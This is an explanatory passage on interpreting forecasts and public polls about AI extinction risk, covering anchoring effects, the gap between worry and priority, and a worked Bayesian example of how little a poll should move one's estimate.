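These contests use ordinary questions about the near future. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists other kinds of questions on which researchers have yet to test AI models, including what would follow if some other event happened first. An AI model can give a sensible second opinion about hospitals in 2029, but it has no more of a track record than anyone else on extinction by 2100.

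### Reading a poll about AI danger

When the institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely extinction from AI was by 2100, the median answer was 2 percent, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The institute then showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities and asked again. As Karger told 80,000 Hours, the median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

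The second figure isn't trustworthy either, because a follow-up found that several people chose the lowest number on the list. Somebody who says 2 percent may mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Officials use numbers loosely too. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the American consumer protection and competition agency, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at perhaps 15 percent. At the time of the interview, nobody had given the list of rare events to the experts or superforecasters, so their figures may be less reliable than they look.

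Polls that don't use probabilities have a different problem, because people can worry about something without making it a priority. In the 2016 British poll, 36 percent saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival. When Americans in 2025 could name any problem as the country's most important, fewer than one in a hundred named technology. The questions and countries differ, but the same person could give both answers, believing the danger is real while caring more about the price of food. A headline based on the first question will sound far more alarming than one based on the second. Tracking how similar people answer the same question each year is more informative than either figure.

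Polls are good evidence of what people want and will tolerate, which a government needs to know. They may also provide some evidence on matters that people see for themselves. In the spring 2026 survey, about two-thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships. The share was almost the same among the experts, who have no obvious advantage on that question.

A poll should barely change a reader's mind about whether machines will cause a catastrophe. Suppose a poll had a 90 percent chance of finding that most people were worried if the danger were real, and an 80 percent chance if it were not, because films and headlines would worry them anyway. That finding would be only 9/8 times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not, so somebody who had put the chance of danger at 10 percent should raise it to about 11 percent.
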